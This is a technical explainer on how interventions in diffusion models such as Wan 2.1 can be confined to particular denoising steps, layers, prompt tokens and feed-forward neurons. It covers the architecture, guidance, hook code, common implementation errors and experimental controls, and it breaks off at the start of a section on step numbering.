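# Targeting interventions in a diffusion model by step, layer, prompt token and hidden neuron

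## How a text-conditioned diffusion model produces an image or video

A text-conditioned diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into an image or video. It starts with an array of random numbers and removes noise from it over a series of steps, each of which also takes the prompt as input. The model then decodes the final array into the image or video. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Wan all work this way.

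Most users change only the prompt, but anyone who has the weights can also change the numbers that pass between the model's parts while it runs. Such a change, called an intervention, affects a single generation and leaves the weights unchanged. It can apply to the whole network or only to a target, which can be a set of denoising steps, layers, prompt words, or individual units in the network's feed-forward parts. These targets are at different points in one computation, and it is hard to interpret an intervention at any of them without knowing what the computation does there.

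Wan 2.1 is a convenient example of that computation. *Wan* (Wan Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes this open video generator in two sizes, with 14 billion and 1.3 billion parameters. The numbers below are for the smaller one, which fits on a consumer graphics card.

### The prompt and the latent

Wan consists of a text encoder, an autoencoder and, between them, a large network called the denoiser, which removes the noise. Alibaba trained the autoencoder and the denoiser, but used Google's existing text encoder without changing its weights.

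The text encoder, a multilingual language model called umT5, splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and produces one vector for each. From here on, "prompt token" means that vector. umT5 computes each vector from the whole prompt, so in "a red car beside a blue house", the vector for "car" can contain information about the color red.

The denoiser always receives 512 of these vectors. Alibaba's model code fills the unused slots with zeros, passes all 512 vectors through a small two-layer network, and doesn't mask the filler. With a six-word prompt, the denoiser can therefore attend to a handful of meaningful vectors and about five hundred copies of a filler vector.

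A five-second clip of 81 frames at 832 by 480 pixels holds about 97 million colour values, too many to denoise directly, so the model works on a compressed version called the latent. Wan's autoencoder compresses the clip by a factor of 4 in time and 8 in each spatial direction, except for the first frame, which it compresses only in space. It stores 16 numbers at each remaining position. The resulting latent has 21 × 60 × 104 positions and about 2.1 million numbers. Training uses both the encoder and the decoder, but generating from text needs only the decoder because the latent starts as pure noise and there is no clip to compress.

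The denoiser first cuts the latent into patches. Alibaba's *Wan T2V 1.3B* configuration sets the patch size to 1 × 2 × 2, which divides the latent into 21 × 30 × 52 = 32,760 positions. Each position covers 16 × 16 pixels over about four frames, and the denoiser represents it as a vector of 1,536 numbers.

### Denoising and the schedule

Wan's training follows a recipe called flow matching. Take a real clip's latent $x_1$ and an array of random noise $x_0$, pick a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mix them:

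$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$$

The straight line from the noise $x_0$ to the clip $x_1$ has a constant velocity, $v = x_1 - x_0$. The network $u$ receives the mixture $x_t$, the prompt vectors $c$ and the time $t$, and training minimises the squared difference between its output $u(x_t, c, t)$ and $v$.

To generate, one starts at $t=0$ with noise and follows the predicted velocity in small moves. In the simplest version a move is

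$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Delta t \cdot u(x_t, c, t)$$

and each such pass of the loop is one diffusion step. The Wan Team gives about 50 as the typical number. Older models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned to predict the noise itself, with a different mixing formula, but the loop has the same shape.

At any step, following the predicted velocity $u$ in a straight line to the end gives $x_t + (1-t)\,u$, the network's current estimate of the finished latent. This estimate is blurry early on because the output that minimises squared error is the average of all the velocities compatible with the input, and nearly pure noise is compatible with almost any clip that fits the prompt. As the latent becomes less noisy, fewer clips are compatible with it and the estimate sharpens.

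A step number by itself does not fix how noisy the latent is. That depends on the schedule, the rule that assigns a noise level to each step. Write $\sigma = 1-t$ for the share of noise in the mixture. Flow-matching samplers commonly take evenly spaced values of $\sigma$ and bend them with a "shift" $s$:

$$\sigma' = \frac{s\,\sigma}{1 + (s-1)\,\sigma}$$

With $s=1$ the schedule is unchanged, and the mixture is half noise halfway through the steps. A larger shift makes the sampler spend more of its steps at high noise. Sample code for Alibaba's *Wan2.1 FLF2V 14B 720P* (2025) sets the shift to 3 for 480-pixel video and 5 for 720-pixel video, while the model card of Alibaba's *Wan2.1 T2V 1.3B* recommends 8 to 12. Halfway through the steps, the latent is still 75% noise at a shift of 3, 89% at 8 and 92% at 12. So "step 25 of 50" can refer to quite different stages of a generation, and a finding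 about "early steps" in one model may concern noise levels that another model reaches late. The numbering of training timesteps can also cause confusion because it runs downwards in software, usually from 1,000 at pure noise to 0 at the finished latent.

### Inside one transformer block

The denoiser in Wan is a diffusion transformer, a stack of blocks with the same design but separate weights. The small version has 30 blocks, according to the model card, and "layer" below means a block's position in the stack. Each block has three sublayers, in this order: self-attention, cross-attention and a feed-forward network.

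None of the three replaces the vectors it receives. Each computes something from them and adds the result. With $x$ for the vectors at all 32,760 positions, Alibaba's code amounts to

$$x \leftarrow x + g_1 \odot \text{SelfAttn}(m_1(x))$$
$$x \leftarrow x + \text{CrossAttn}(\text{norm}(x),\, c)$$
$$x \leftarrow x + g_2 \odot \text{FFN}(m_2(x))$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies vectors element by element, and norm rescales each vector to a standard size. The functions $m_1$ and $m_2$ also rescale each vector, then stretch and shift it by amounts that depend on the time $t$. The gates $g_1$ and $g_2$ depend on $t$ too, and the network receives the noise level through these four functions. Cross-attention in Wan has no gate or time-dependent scaling, so the noise level affects it only through what the other sublayers have already added to $x$.

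The running vector $x$ is the residual stream. Because every sublayer only adds to it, the vector at a position after the last block equals the input patch plus 90 contributions, three from each of the 30 blocks. A final linear layer turns this vector into a small piece of the predicted velocity. The additive structure makes interventions tractable, because a single contribution can be deleted, enlarged or swapped. Only the earlier contributions stay exactly as they were, though. Every later sublayer computes its contribution from the altered sum, so removing a term almost never changes the output by that term alone.

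Self-attention and cross-attention both use the formula

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The block multiplies each position's vector by learned matrices to get a query (a row of $Q$), a key (a row of $K$) and a value (a row of $V$). The product $QK^{\top}$ scores every query against every key, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output at a position is the weighted average of the values. Each attention sublayer in Wan does this in twelve parallel "heads", each using vectors of 128 numbers, and a final matrix merges the results.

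In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the latent. Every position reads from every other position across all frames, which helps the parts of a clip fit together. In cross-attention, the queries come from the latent, while the keys and values come from the prompt tokens. The prompt enters the denoiser only through cross-attention. Each head has a table of cross-attention weights, called the attention map, with 32,760 rows and 512 columns. Each column holds the weights that all positions give to one token. Reshaping a column to 21 × 30 × 52 shows where in the clip that token gets the most weight, which is why attention maps are a popular way to study these models.

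The feed-forward network mixes nothing between positions. It takes the vector $z$ at one position and computes

$$h = \text{GELU}(W_1 z + b_1), \qquad \text{FFN}(z) = W_2 h + b_2$$

where GELU is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers nearly unchanged and flattens negative ones to about zero. The middle vector $h$ has 8,960 entries in the small Wan model, and each entry is one hidden neuron. Across 30 blocks that makes 268,800 of them. (The 14-billion-parameter model has 40 blocks of 13,824.) Neuron number $i$ does two things: its row of $W_1$ determines what makes it active, and its column of $W_2$ determines the direction that it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

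The phrase "the activation of a neuron" is therefore imprecise. One neuron has 32,760 activations in a single pass through the network, one per position, and a new set at every diffusion step. The same 30 blocks, with the same weights, run at every step from 1 to 50. In the later Wan 2.2, however, different expert models handle different denoising timesteps, according to Alibaba's project description, *Wan*. "Layer 12" can therefore refer to different weights early and late in the same generation.

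### Three architectures

Wan's arrangement is one of three that recur in work on interventions, and results do not always carry over from one to another.

The oldest is the U-Net, used in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL. Its input blocks work on a shrinking grid and feed a set of middle blocks, and its output blocks then expand the grid again (Abuzuraiq and Pasquier, 2025, *Explainability-in-Action*). Most of the computation is convolution, which combines neighbouring places, with self-attention and cross-attention sublayers inserted at several grid sizes. For a 512-pixel image, Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from a latent of 64 × 64 places and shrinks it to 8 × 8 in the middle. Depth is therefore tied to resolution, so if changing the middle blocks alters an image's composition and changing the outer blocks alters its texture, grid size alone may explain the difference. Skip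 connections carry values from the input blocks directly to output blocks of the same size, so part of the signal bypasses the middle blocks and any intervention there.

Diffusion transformers with cross-attention, such as Wan and the image models PixArt-alpha and SANA, use the same grid of positions in every block, so a difference between block 3 and block 25 cannot come from resolution. The prompt tokens also stay fixed. Alibaba's code for Wan passes the same 512 vectors to every block, and no block changes them. SANA differs from the other two in its self-attention, which uses a linear formula without the softmax and takes less compute. Its feed-forward network also contains a small convolution that mixes information from neighbouring positions in the hidden units, so a "hidden neuron" in SANA is not quite the same as one in Wan.

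FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 process the text as a second stream alongside the image. The Wan Team calls this design MM-DiT, for multimodal diffusion transformer, and places the video models HunyuanVideo and Mochi in the same family. Each block computes queries, keys and values for text and image with separate weights, concatenates the two sequences, and runs a single attention operation over them, so it has no cross-attention sublayer. In the later part of FLUX, the two streams share weights. Image positions attend to text tokens, as in Wan, but text tokens also attend to the image and to each other, and the feed-forward networks update them too. By the middle of the stack, the vector for the token "car" contains a good deal of information about the image being generated.

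An attention weight therefore means different things in cross-attention and joint attention. In cross-attention, the weights from one image position to the text tokens must sum to 1, even if the prompt has little to do with that part of the picture, so they show only how much weight each token gets relative to the others. In joint attention, the weights to text and image tokens together sum to 1, so a position can place almost none of its weight on the text. Raising one word's weight in Wan, which uses cross-attention, reduces the weight on other words, while in FLUX, which uses joint attention, it also reduces the weight on the rest of the image.

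### Running the network with and without the prompt

A model that simply follows the loop above tends to produce pictures that match the prompt only loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced. During training one replaces the prompt with an empty one some of the time, so that a single network learns to denoise both with and without a description. At each step of generation one then runs the network twice, and exaggerates the difference:

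$$u_{\text{guided}} = u(x_t, \varnothing, t) + w\,\big[\,u(x_t, c, t) - u(x_t, \varnothing, t)\,\big]$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w=1$ the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Alibaba recommends a scale of 6 for the small Wan model. Many users replace the empty prompt with a "negative prompt", a list of things to steer away from. Alibaba's sample code uses a long one that includes blurred details and extra fingers.

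With guidance, the effect of an intervention depends on which passes it alters. Suppose an intervention changes the network's output by $\delta$. If it changes both passes equally, the guided prediction also changes by $\delta$. If it changes only the pass with the prompt, the guided prediction changes by $w\delta$, which is six times as much at Alibaba's setting. Two experimenters who scale the same neuron by the same factor can therefore get very different pictures if only one of them alters both passes. This is easy to miss because most software hides the second pass. An intervention on a prompt token always gets the full multiplier, because the token exists only in the pass with the prompt.

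While looking for ways to make Wan faster, the Wan Team found that its predictions with and without the prompt become notably similar in the later stages of sampling. They also found that the attention output of a given block is similar from one step to another. Their sampler therefore reuses stored results at chosen steps, which makes the large model run 1.62 times as fast. The similarity of the late predictions is only limited evidence that the prompt has most of its effect early, because the small remaining differences evidently still matter to the picture. The sampler applies a correction to keep fine details from degrading.

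### Distillation to a few steps

At fifty steps with two passes each, generating one clip takes a hundred runs of the network. Alibaba reports that the small model takes about four minutes to generate five seconds of video on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer card. Distillation reduces the number of steps by training a new model, the student, to produce results comparable to those of the original model, the teacher, in perhaps one to four steps. The student usually starts as a copy of the teacher. Some methods train the student to reach in one step the point the teacher would reach after several. Distribution matching distillation, developed by Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, mainly trains the student to match the overall distribution of the teacher's outputs, regardless of the path that led to each one. The student often learns from the teacher's guided predictions, in which case it needs no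 second pass.

Some video models now run fast enough that a user can intervene and watch the result as it is generated. Cole, Fiebrink and Grierson (2026), in *Real-Time AttentionBender*, credit today's real-time versions of Wan to few-step distillation, causal attention and self-forcing. With causal attention, each frame draws information only from itself and earlier frames. Self-forcing trains the model on frames it has generated itself.

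Steps can be targeted less precisely in a distilled model. Each step of a four-step student covers as much of the denoising process as a dozen or so of the teacher's steps, and an intervention can't act on only the first half of a step. Distillation also changes the weights. A student that began as a copy of Wan has the same 30 blocks and 8,960 neurons in each, numbered the same way, but neuron 4,000 in block 7 may no longer do what it did in the teacher, so this needs to be tested.

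### Where network bending came from

Researchers were altering the internals of image generators before text-to-image diffusion existed. Much of the early work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce an image in a single pass from a random vector. StyleGAN2, a leading example, first converts the random vector into an intermediate one, $w$, and then feeds $w$ to every layer of the generator. According to *StyleGAN2 Distillation for Feed-forward Image Manipulation* (2020), changing $w$ at different layers changes details at different scales.

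*GANSpace* (2020) used this by finding the directions along which $w$ varies most and applying them to a limited range of layers. One direction turned the head in a portrait but also changed the person's apparent gender. Applying it to only the first three layers turned the head with less change in apparent gender. Another direction changed lighting together with age and hairstyle, and restricting it to the later layers changed the lighting with less effect on the other two. This is a form of layer targeting, although GANSpace changed the inputs to the chosen layers rather than the layers' own computation.

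Broad, Leymarie and Grierson went further in with *Network Bending* (2021). They took a trained StyleGAN2 and inserted extra layers that apply fixed operations, such as scaling and rotation, to its activations. Broad, Berns, Colton and colleagues (2021), in *Active Divergence with Generative Deep Learning*, write the idea out for a network of two layers:

$$u = \sigma\big(W_2\, f(\sigma(W_1 x + b_1),\, y) + b_2\big)$$

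Without $f$, this is an ordinary network with $\sigma$ as its nonlinearity. The inserted function $f$ transforms the first layer's output before it reaches the second, and $y$ controls the strength of the transformation. The weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ do not change. The framework also includes a clustering algorithm that groups features responsible for the same recognisable part of an image, so a user can transform them together. The name comes from circuit bending, in which experimental musicians rewire toys and cheap synthesisers to see what sounds they make. The framework was similarly meant to produce images that the trained model would not otherwise produce.

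The technique needed few changes to work on diffusion models. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier built a version for ComfyUI, a popular graphical interface for image generation, in which a user picks a layer of the U-Net and an operation to insert there. The operation then runs at every denoising step. They note that Dzwonczyk, Cella and Ban had earlier limited such operations to chosen timesteps. StyleGAN2 takes no prompt and finishes an image in one pass, so a user can target only its layers and the features inside them. In *AttentionBender*, Cole and Grierson (2026) applied the technique to Wan, where they could also target prompt tokens and diffusion steps.

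## How an intervention is confined to a target and applied

Any intervention requires choosing where in the network to read a value, what operation to perform on it, and which of its entries to change. An instruction such as "triple neuron 4,000" specifies the operation and the neuron, but not the block, the diffusion steps, the positions in the latent, or whether the change applies to the pass with the prompt, the pass without it, or both.

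The site, the place where one reads the value, limits the other choices because arrays at different sites have different axes. For example, Cole and colleagues let a user alter Wan's attention maps, values and outputs, and the inputs, hidden layer and outputs of each feed-forward network. The hidden layer has a row for each latent position and a column for each neuron, so a user can select neuron 4,000 there but not the word "horse". The user can select "horse" in a cross-attention map, which has a column for that word but none for neurons. Both sites let the user choose a step and block, since the network computes a new array in every block at every step. Wan computes the prompt vectors only once, however, so editing the vector for "horse" affects all 30 blocks and every step unless the software restores the original partway through.

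With $h$ for the array at the site and $f$ for the operation, the intervention is

$$h' = h + m \odot \big(f(h) - h\big)$$

where the mask $m$ contains a 1 for each entry to change and a 0 for each entry to leave alone. The mask is usually a product of simpler ones:

$$m_{s,l,p,i} = a_s\, b_l\, c_p\, d_i$$

Here $s$ is the diffusion step, $l$ the block, $p$ the latent position and $i$ the unit. For an attention map, the mask is over tokens instead of units. A global modification sets $m=1$ everywhere, so that $h' = f(h)$. Cole and colleagues warn that global changes often destroy the latent, leaving nothing to interpret.

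Suppose someone triples the activations of 1,000 of the 8,960 hidden neurons in each of the first 10 of Wan's 30 blocks, at 3 of 10 steps. Together, these restrictions select about 1.1% of the hidden activations in the generation. For a five-second clip, that is still close to a billion numbers per guidance pass, because the mask includes all 32,760 positions.

A product of masks selects every combination of the chosen blocks and units. Choosing neurons 2,000 to 2,999 in blocks 0 to 9 therefore selects the same index numbers in ten networks with separate weights. Neuron 2,000 in block 0 shares only its index with neuron 2,000 in block 9. Targeting one neuron in block 3 and a different one in block 20 requires a sum of two products, which users can't specify with one slider for layers and another for neurons.

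The entries of $m$ can also be fractions. In *SteeringDiffusion*, Wu and Summa (2026) add a learned adjustment to the activations of Stable Diffusion and multiply it by a step mask that rises smoothly from near 0 to 1 late in denoising. They chose this mask because appearance and texture are easiest to change near the end.

A zero in the mask prevents only direct edits to an entry. Once an edit at step 2 changes the latent, activations at step 3 and later will differ from those of the unedited run, even where the mask is zero.

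### What the different operations can show

Most experiments use one of six operations. They look alike in code, but they support different conclusions.

| Operation | $f(h)$ | What a clear effect on the image suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | $\alpha h$ | The image depends on how strong this activation is |
| Noise | $h + \sigma\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ random | The image is sensitive to disturbance here |
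| Thresholding | $h$ above a cut-off, a fixed floor below it | The weak activations matter |
| Ablation | 0, or the average of $h$ | The component is necessary for whatever disappeared |
| Patching | $h$ from a run on another prompt | The activation is sufficient to bring in whatever appeared |
| Steering | $h + \beta v$, with $v$ a chosen direction | Later layers respond to the direction $v$ |

A component is necessary for something in the picture if removing the component makes that thing disappear. It is sufficient if supplying its activity makes the thing appear where it was missing. Sensitivity is a much weaker property, which means only that disturbing the component changes the picture in some way. Nearly every part of a trained network is sensitive to a large enough disturbance. For example, if heavy noise in an early block ruins a face, this shows that later blocks need normal input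 from that block, but it shows very little about how the model generates faces.

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary by replacing its output, and the choice of replacement value matters. Zero is an ordinary value for a hidden neuron after GELU, but it may be unusual for an attention head whose output always contains some constant part. Removing that constant can damage the image for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts keeps the constant part and removes only what varies. With either replacement, a null result is harder to interpret, because the component may do nothing, other components may do the same job, or later layers may compensate for the loss.

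Patching is better suited to testing sufficiency. A researcher runs the model on two prompts from the same initial noise, such as "a horse" and "a unicorn", and copies a chosen activation from the unicorn run into the horse run. If a horn appears, the copied activation was enough to produce it in that setting. Copying from the horse run into the unicorn run tests necessity, using a realistic replacement instead of zero. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues, 2025) patches attention activations to find where image models control the words written inside a picture, such as the lettering on a sign. It traces this control to less than 1% of the parameters, all in attention layers.

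The direction used for steering is usually the average activation for prompts with an attribute minus the average for prompts without it. Adding this direction to a new run may well produce the attribute, but this shows only that the later layers react to it. The model may never produce the direction by itself, or may produce the attribute in some other way. Abuzuraiq's *Model Bending (ComfyUI)* adds the same constant to every entry of a middle layer of SDXL-Turbo. This has the same algebraic form as steering, but the direction is arbitrary, so it is a test of sensitivity.

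*Patch Explorer* (Grabe, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface for manipulating single cross-attention heads in a diffusion U-Net, and identifies two heads in layer 9 that seem to produce a unicorn's horn. Multiplying the heads' output by 0 removes the horn, and multiplying it by a larger number exaggerates it. The same scaling works on other horned animals, which suggests that the heads produce horns in general. For the prompt "Pegasus", replacing the heads' output with their output for "unicorn" adds a horn to the winged horse.

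So there is evidence for both necessity and partial sufficiency. The sufficiency is partial because the user selects the image patches where the replacement happens, which partly determines where the horn appears. The rest of the network is also producing a horse's head for the horn to sit on.

Recording an activation without changing it gives weaker evidence than any of these operations. An attention map may show heavy weight from one region to the token "horn" even if the resulting values contribute little to the picture. Maliha and Hougen (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*) therefore first map where each token contributes, then alter the prompt to test whether the maps are causally faithful.

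### Writing the hook

The usual way to implement all this is a hook, a function that the software runs whenever a chosen part of the network finishes computing. The hook receives the output and can return a replacement. Its main difficulty is that a feed-forward network receives only activations. It has no access to the step number or the prompt, so the sampling loop has to supply that information:

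```
state = {step: none, branch: none}

def make_hook(block):
    def hook(module, inputs, h):        # h: batch x position x neuron
        if state.step   not in STEPS:    return h
        if block        not in BLOCKS:   return h
        if state.branch not in BRANCHES: return h
        log(state.step, block, state.branch)
        return h + mask * (f(h) - h)    # mask over positions and neurons
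    return hook

handles = [attach(make_hook(n), model.blocks[n].ffn[1]) for n in 0..29]
try:
    for step, t in enumerate(timesteps):
        state.step = step
        state.branch = "prompt"; u_c = model(x, t, prompt)
        state.branch = "empty";  u_0 = model(x, t, empty_prompt)
        x = sampler_update(x, u_0 + w * (u_c - u_0), t)
finally:
    for handle in handles: handle.remove()
```

In Wan, `ffn[1]` is the GELU stage of the feed-forward network, so its output is the hidden layer. The last line of the hook applies the mask formula and creates a new array, which is safer than writing into `h` because other code may still be using `h`.

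### Where implementations go wrong

Many hooks find the step number by counting how often they run, which works only if the sampler calls the network once per step. Heun's method, a common second-order sampler, calls it once at the current noise level and again at the end of a trial move, then averages the two velocities. If guidance also takes two passes, each step involves four calls, and a hook that counts calls as steps reaches its "step 10" after two and a half real steps. The evaluation at the end of the trial move also uses the next step's noise level, so the experimenter has to decide which step it belongs to.

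Some second-order samplers, such as DPM++ 2M, avoid the extra call by reusing the previous step's prediction. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier used DPM++ 2M for their examples with Stable Diffusion 1.4. With such a sampler, an edit at step 10 also directly affects the update at step 11, even if the hook is off by then.

Guidance causes different mistakes because models organise its conditional and unconditional passes differently. Cache-DiT's *DBCache Design*, documentation for a library that speeds up diffusion transformers, lists Wan 2.1 and Qwen-Image among the models that run the passes as separate calls. SDXL joins them into one batch, according to *Caching*, Hugging Face's guide to its Diffusers library. The SDXL tutorial *Attribute Vector Steering in Stable Diffusion* explains that the first axis of a cross-attention output has length 2, with the unconditional half first, and uses only the conditional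 half to compute a steering vector. Guidance would multiply the effect of an edit to the conditional pass alone, but a hook that ignores this axis edits both passes, which greatly reduces that effect.

An intervention on a prompt token can also affect an unrelated word in the negative prompt, which is worse than having a weak effect. If token 5 is "horse" in the prompt and "blurry" in the negative prompt, a hook that alters column 5 in both halves of the batch will alter the model's response to both words.

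Attention maps are a practical problem because fast software never stores them. A fused attention kernel computes the scores, the softmax and the weighted average in small tiles, and keeps only the final output. For a five-second clip, a single self-attention map in the small Wan model would hold about 12.9 billion weights across its twelve heads. At two bytes each, that is nearly 26 gigabytes, more than the memory of an RTX 4090. A cross-attention map has only about 200 million weights, or 0.4 gigabytes per block, which is small enough to replace the kernel with ordinary code that computes the map explicitly. Cole and Grierson (2025), in *Attention of a Kiss*, built a tool to extract these maps from Wan.

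Some edits don't require access to the attention map. Multiplying one token's finished attention weights by $\alpha$ has exactly the same effect as multiplying that token's value vector by $\alpha$, because the output is a sum of weights times values. An experiment that replaces the attention kernel should also use the replacement for its unedited comparison, because the two kernels round numbers differently.

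Caching can stop a correctly written hook from working as intended. Hugging Face's guide describes several methods that store a layer's output and reuse it at later steps. A hook inside a skipped layer does not run, and if the stored output was edited, the edit continues into steps that the mask excludes. TaylorSeer extrapolates a layer's output between full computations, which are five steps apart in the guide's example. FasterCache may skip the pass without the prompt and estimate it from the pass with the prompt, so an edit to one pass spreads to both. FirstBlockCache skips the later layers when the early ones have changed little since the previous step, so an edit to the early layers can affect which layers run. It is best to turn all of these methods off for an experiment.

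The log in the pseudo-code catches most of these errors with little effort. If the masks select every step, block and branch, a run with ten steps, 30 blocks and two separate passes per step should produce 600 entries. A total of 300 suggests batched guidance, about 1,200 suggests a second-order sampler, and an irregular shortfall suggests a cache.

Finally, an edit can carry over into the next run. The simplest cause is a hook that nobody removed, so the pseudo-code removes its hook in a `finally` clause, which runs even after a crash. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier's bending module becomes part of the model once a user inserts it, so it can carry over too. Cole and colleagues replace whole classes of Wan's code at startup, and the new versions look up the user's current settings each time they run. This suits live performance, but any setting left on will also affect the next clip.

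Real-time streaming versions of Wan cache the attention keys and values of earlier frames to avoid recomputing them. Cole and colleagues found that this cache can weaken or override a setting change made mid-video. Through the same cache, frames generated during an edit can influence later frames after the edit has ended. Their tool has buttons to reset or disable the cache, but using them shortens how long the video stays coherent. A good general test for leftover effects is to clear all caches after the experiment, generate the unedited clip again, and check that it matches the first version exactly.

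### How many targets there are

With ten diffusion steps, the 268,800 hidden neurons of the small Wan model give 2,688,000 combinations of one neuron and one step. Based on Alibaba's figure of four minutes for a 50-step clip, a ten-step clip would take roughly 48 seconds. Testing every combination once on a single RTX 4090 would then take about four years, or twelve with three seeds each. Testing every pair of neurons is infeasible, since there are 36 billion pairs even at a single step.

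Even with real-time generation, someone who watched the effect of each neuron for one second would need 75 hours to see them all for one prompt and one seed. The same model has far fewer cross-attention heads, and ablating all 360 in turn would take under five hours.

Choosing which neurons to target requires either a search method or a hypothesis about where to look. The simplest search is to halve the target repeatedly, each time keeping the half that still produces the effect. If a single neuron were responsible, 19 rounds would find it. If the effect depends on many neurons acting together, the search may stall early because neither half produces the effect alone.

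A gradient can cover all the neurons at once. Let $y$ be some score of the output, such as a classifier's confidence that the picture contains a horn. Then

$$\Delta y \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i}\,(h'_i - h_i)$$

estimates how much each neuron's edit would change the score, without a separate run for each neuron. The approximation is reliable only for small edits. A full ablation is often a large one, so the method serves to draw up a shortlist for real interventions.

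A hypothesis can also reduce the number of neurons to test. For example, one might compare activations on prompts with and without "unicorn", predict that the neurons with the largest difference contribute to the horn, and test only those.

Any wide search also produces false positives. If one neuron in a thousand appears to change the chosen attribute by chance, a scan of the small Wan model will yield about 269 such neurons, and a person looking for interesting pictures will find them convincing. The neurons that pass the search need to be tested again on prompts and seeds not used to select them.

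### Three tools and their targets

Patch Explorer, DreamReader and the bending nodes for ComfyUI make different parts of this space easy to reach.

| | Patch Explorer, by Grabe and colleagues | DreamReader, by Prakash and colleagues | ComfyUI nodes, by Abuzuraiq and Pasquier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | A range of timesteps | A schedule in the configuration | Every later step for U-Net bending; chosen timesteps also available |
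| Depth | A layer of the U-Net | Any named module | Any layer in the model tree |
| Finer target | One cross-attention head, at selected patches | A head or a learned feature | None within a layer by default |
| Prompt | An alternative text for the chosen patches | The text encoder's activations | The prompt's embedding |
| Operations | Scaling, replacement | Ablation, patching, steering, stitching, feature edits | Noise, arithmetic, rotation, custom operations |

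Patch Explorer gives the most precise control over position of the three. A user sees a grid of patches for each attention head and paints over the ones to change, for example to place the horn on the Pegasus's head. The tool is useful for forming a hypothesis about one image but slow for testing it on many.

*DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit designed for larger experiments. The user writes a configuration file that names the modules, steps, operation and strength, and the software runs the whole batch. One interface covers localisation (ranking sites by how much disturbing them, for example by ablation, changes the image), steering, and sparse autoencoders, which learn features from a layer's activations. It also covers stitching, where a small trained network translates activations from one model or module to another. Each run records the model version,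 the random seeds and the intervention's full specification, so others can repeat it.

Prakash and colleagues also compare DreamReader with eight other systems, including Patch Explorer, and give their own toolkit full marks in all nine categories. The comparison lists functions and doesn't show whether a finding made with the toolkit is correct. They acknowledge this risk elsewhere, cautioning that localised features may not fully capture the causes of a model's behaviour.

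The ComfyUI plugin is for artists and usually targets a whole layer. Since an operation normally affects every unit in the layer, the results mainly show how sensitive the picture is to a change there. The plugin can also alter the autoencoder, which is less of a focus in the other two tools, or slightly shift the prompt's embedding.

All three tools centre on U-Nets, and Prakash and colleagues list support for FLUX-style models as future work. For a video transformer such as Wan, an experimenter needs custom code or a specialised tool such as AttentionBender.

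### Controls

The edited and unedited runs have to start from the same seed so that they share the same initial noise. Otherwise the two pictures would differ even without the edit. A hook that applies a noise intervention should have its own random number generator. If it shares one with a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, every later draw changes, and the picture changes for a reason unrelated to the target. Running the edit at zero strength is also a useful check. Wu and Summa did this with their steering module and found no difference from the original network beyond rounding error.

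An intervention needs to be tested on more than one seed, because with a particular starting noise, almost any disturbance may switch the picture from one composition to another. Cole and Grierson used three seeds per prompt in their study of Wan to tell consistent effects from accidents. Three is still a small number, since an unrelated disturbance that produced the same change half the time would produce it in all three seeds one time in eight.

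The next comparison is with random targets of equal size. For the unicorn, this would mean zeroing many randomly chosen pairs of heads and counting how often the horn still appears. Without this comparison, the horn might have disappeared only because zeroing almost any pair of heads removes it. The random heads should come from the same layer if the claim is about those particular heads, and from other layers if the claim is about depth.

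A DreamReader experiment shows how the size of a target can make a result hard to interpret. Prakash and colleagues trained an intervention to add spectacles to people and characters in SDXL-Turbo's pictures, and applied it separately to the U-Net's down, middle and up blocks. For the prompt "A photo of Jack Sparrow", they judged the up blocks most effective. But the up blocks contained 36 attention layers, against 24 in the down blocks and 10 in the middle. Intervening there also changed the images most, and lowered the CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well an image matches its prompt, from 0.32 to 0.25. The up blocks may be the best place to add spectacles, or intervening in more layers may simply work better.

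Equal numbers of units don't guarantee equal disturbance either. Tripling a neuron adds twice its current activation, so tripling a hundred silent neurons does almost nothing, while tripling a hundred busy ones may wreck the image. For hidden neurons one can measure the disturbance where it enters the residual stream:

$$r = \frac{\lVert W_2\,(h' - h)\rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

Here $W_2$ is the feed-forward network's output matrix and $x$ is the residual stream before the addition. If the model multiplies the sublayer's output by a gate, as Wan does, the numerator should include the gate too. The strength of the random interventions is adjusted until their $r$ matches that of the real one. If intervening on the chosen neurons adds a horn, while equally large random interventions only make the output messier, the choice of neurons explains the horn better than the size of the disturbance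 does.

Wu and Summa instead match interventions by their effect on the output. They compare their steering method with LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model with a small set of extra weights, at settings where both preserve the original picture's content about equally well. At these settings, steering shifts the style 33% to 80% more than LoRA does. The 80% figure comes from the loosest match, where steering also changed the content slightly more (0.867 against 0.877 for LoRA, on a similarity scale where 1 means no change). The 41% advantage at the closest match (0.931 against 0.930) is safer to rely on.

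## Targeting diffusion steps

A step target is the set of diffusion steps at which an intervention is active, represented by the factor $a_s$ in the mask formula. The intervention can be anything the software can switch on and off, such as a scaled neuron or a different prompt. Because most models run the same weights at every step, a step target selects part of the denoising process rather than part of the network. Steps differ mainly in how noisy the latent is.

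### Step number, timestep and noise level

People describe when an intervention happened by its step number, its timestep (the number from 1,000 down to 0 that the sampler feeds to the network) or the noise level $\sigma$. Two interventions that match on one of these measures can differ on another.

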